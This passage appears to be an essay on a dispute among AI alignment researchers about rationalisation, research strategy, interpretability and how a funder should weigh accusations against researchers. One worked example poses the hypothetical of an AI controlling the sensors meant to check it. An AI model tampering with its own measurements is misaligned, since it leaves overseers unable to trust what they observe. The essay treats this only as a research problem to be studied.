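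Sam Marks, who leads Anthropic's research on supervising AI at tasks that people can't easily check, asked Ngo which of his claims would still hold if a reader rejected his view of how science works. Ngo wants researchers to investigate surprising phenomena without asking whether an approach works yet. Marks thinks simple methods have to come first, because otherwise nobody can tell whether a complicated one adds anything. He therefore saw nothing suspicious in Christiano's decision to build training on human feedback before moving on to debate. Ngo replied that he "mostly" didn't feel able to separate his claims from his view of science, at least not without a lot of work.

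If the claim in Ngo's essay that researchers were rationalising depends on his idea of good science, a funder who rejects that idea should discount the claim as well. She would be counting one disagreement twice if she marked a researcher down for his agenda and again for deceiving himself about it.

Marks accepted more of the criticism than Ngo might have expected. He said he would have made the same choices as Christiano and should change course if those choices had made things worse, but he wanted Ngo to show that they had. He argued that current models could cause much more havoc than they do, and that people can read a rough account of a model's reasoning in ordinary language, which might not have been true of other kinds of AI. Ngo answered that nobody can reliably evaluate what would have happened otherwise, and that he cared more about how much people were rationalising. But the extent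 of people's rationalising isn't obviously easier to judge.

The two also disagreed about interpretability. Marks said that many people who study the insides of models consider their own field full of shoddy work and illusory progress, and that practical uses are a good way to find out which insights are real. Ngo praised the early work of Chris Olah's team on how small parts of networks compute, but was unenthusiastic about the typical paper and about later work with sparse autoencoders, which split a model's activity into features that people can try to interpret. They seem to agree that much of the work is poor, but they disagree about whether to recognise good work by its usefulness or by how much it explains.

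Another reader offered a simpler explanation for the whole dispute, which is that people with different assumptions choose different strategies, even if neither side is very biased. Someone who expects AI systems to do most of the alignment work will mind much less if today's research also makes those systems more capable. So will someone who cares more about how good the future is if humanity survives than about the chance of survival. This reader agreed that people rationalise, but thought this explained less of the dispute than Ngo believed.

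### Signs that a critic has no evidence about the person

Some dismissals leave the researcher no way to answer them. Wentworth's account of flinching has this problem, because he expects a new justification each time one fails. Part of Ngo's account has it too. A reader pointed out that Christiano had left OpenAI for a small theory organisation, which is odd if he joined for influence. Ngo replied that the benefits of working at such a company fall after a few years, so his explanation was consistent with people leaving. It may be, but then neither staying nor leaving is much evidence of why someone joined.

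An accusation is better if it comes with a question whose answer could support or weaken it. Suppose a funder thinks there is a 50% chance that an applicant is avoiding the sensor problem. If 90% of people who are avoiding it say that partial progress is useful, and 80% of those who have thought it through say the same, hearing the applicant say so raises her estimate only to 53%. She could instead ask him to explain how his method would fail if the AI controlled the sensors. If 70% of those who have thought the problem through could do this well, and 20% of those avoiding it could, a good answer would lower her estimate to 22% and a bad one would raise it to 73%.

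The same applies to what Marks said about Ngo. He told Ngo that he was overconfident in his ability to recognise real progress and had fallen for a trap. Ngo found it hard to convey why he thought agent foundations was going well. Marks did at least say that practical use would persuade him, but a theorist who expects to need decades can't supply that yet. For now, Marks's remark is mostly a disagreement about assumptions, worded as a criticism of Ngo's judgement.

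**The same explanation applies equally well to the critic.** One reader told Ngo that his contrarian essays had won him status too. Ngo said that people should be more sceptical of him, since he was recommending sacrifices after collecting money and prestige from OpenAI. He proposed that the community treat justifications that depend on hard-to-evaluate alternatives as "rationalization by default", unless the person has shown a lot of integrity. The mathematician's case for his theorems includes one such justification, the claim that developers would otherwise have failed, which nobody can check. If the funder applied Ngo's rule evenly, she would have to suspect almost everyone in the field, including the researchers Ngo admires.

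**Two critics who judged the field short of talent each proposed recruiting from the discipline whose methods they already preferred.** Wentworth wants physicists, who would form a community mostly separate from the existing field. The 2023 advocate of empirical work wanted the best machine-learning researchers, and remarked that the few people on OpenAI's alignment team weren't the company's most celebrated researchers. Both could be right that the field needs stronger people. But "not good enough" here partly means "not trained to see the problem my way", so a funder should ask for evidence of weakness that both critics would accept, such as errors in published work.

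**The researcher doesn't recognise the description.** One reader of Soares's review thought critics needn't state an opponent's view perfectly but should at least quote what the opponent wrote, because otherwise they may be arguing with a stereotype. Wentworth doesn't quote the researchers he is explaining, and Alice, Bob and Carol are invented. The −4 reviewer doesn't do much better in saying it is as if Wentworth were trying to gaslight people into believing that alignment is dead. Wentworth had written that his hope for the field was "basically dead", a different and much less sinister claim.

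A critic who dismisses a researcher in general terms never has to correct anything, whereas a specific accusation about someone's conduct can turn out to be false. Ngo wrote that Dario Amodei, who led the relevant team at OpenAI and now runs Anthropic, had been unwilling to hold back even a paper on scaling laws, the predictable improvement of models with size, data and computing power. Readers produced evidence that OpenAI had held the paper for about six months, and one had heard from a well-placed source that Amodei opposed publishing it. Ngo withdrew the claim, saying he had inferred it from Amodei's role in the work.

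A reader mentioned that Yudkowsky had once warmly praised a paper on training models with human feedback to write summaries. Yudkowsky later explained that he liked it because the researchers had foreseen that the method would break if they pushed it too hard, and had measured when. Because he had no stake in OpenAI's success and rejected most of its approach to safety, his approval is better evidence of the paper's quality than anything its researchers could say to defend it. Ngo said it moved him slightly towards thinking the research had been a reasonable bet at the time.

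Researchers can supply evidence about their own motives. Ngo suspects that people at AI companies claim to work on safety while really helping their employer to win. Marks suggested testing this by asking whether he would be glad for every competitor to have his results, and said that for the most part he would. He also volunteered that he had been publishing less, which might be a bad sign, and gave reasons that included commercial secrecy. A funder can similarly ask a theorist whether he'd be glad to see an experimenter solve his problem first.
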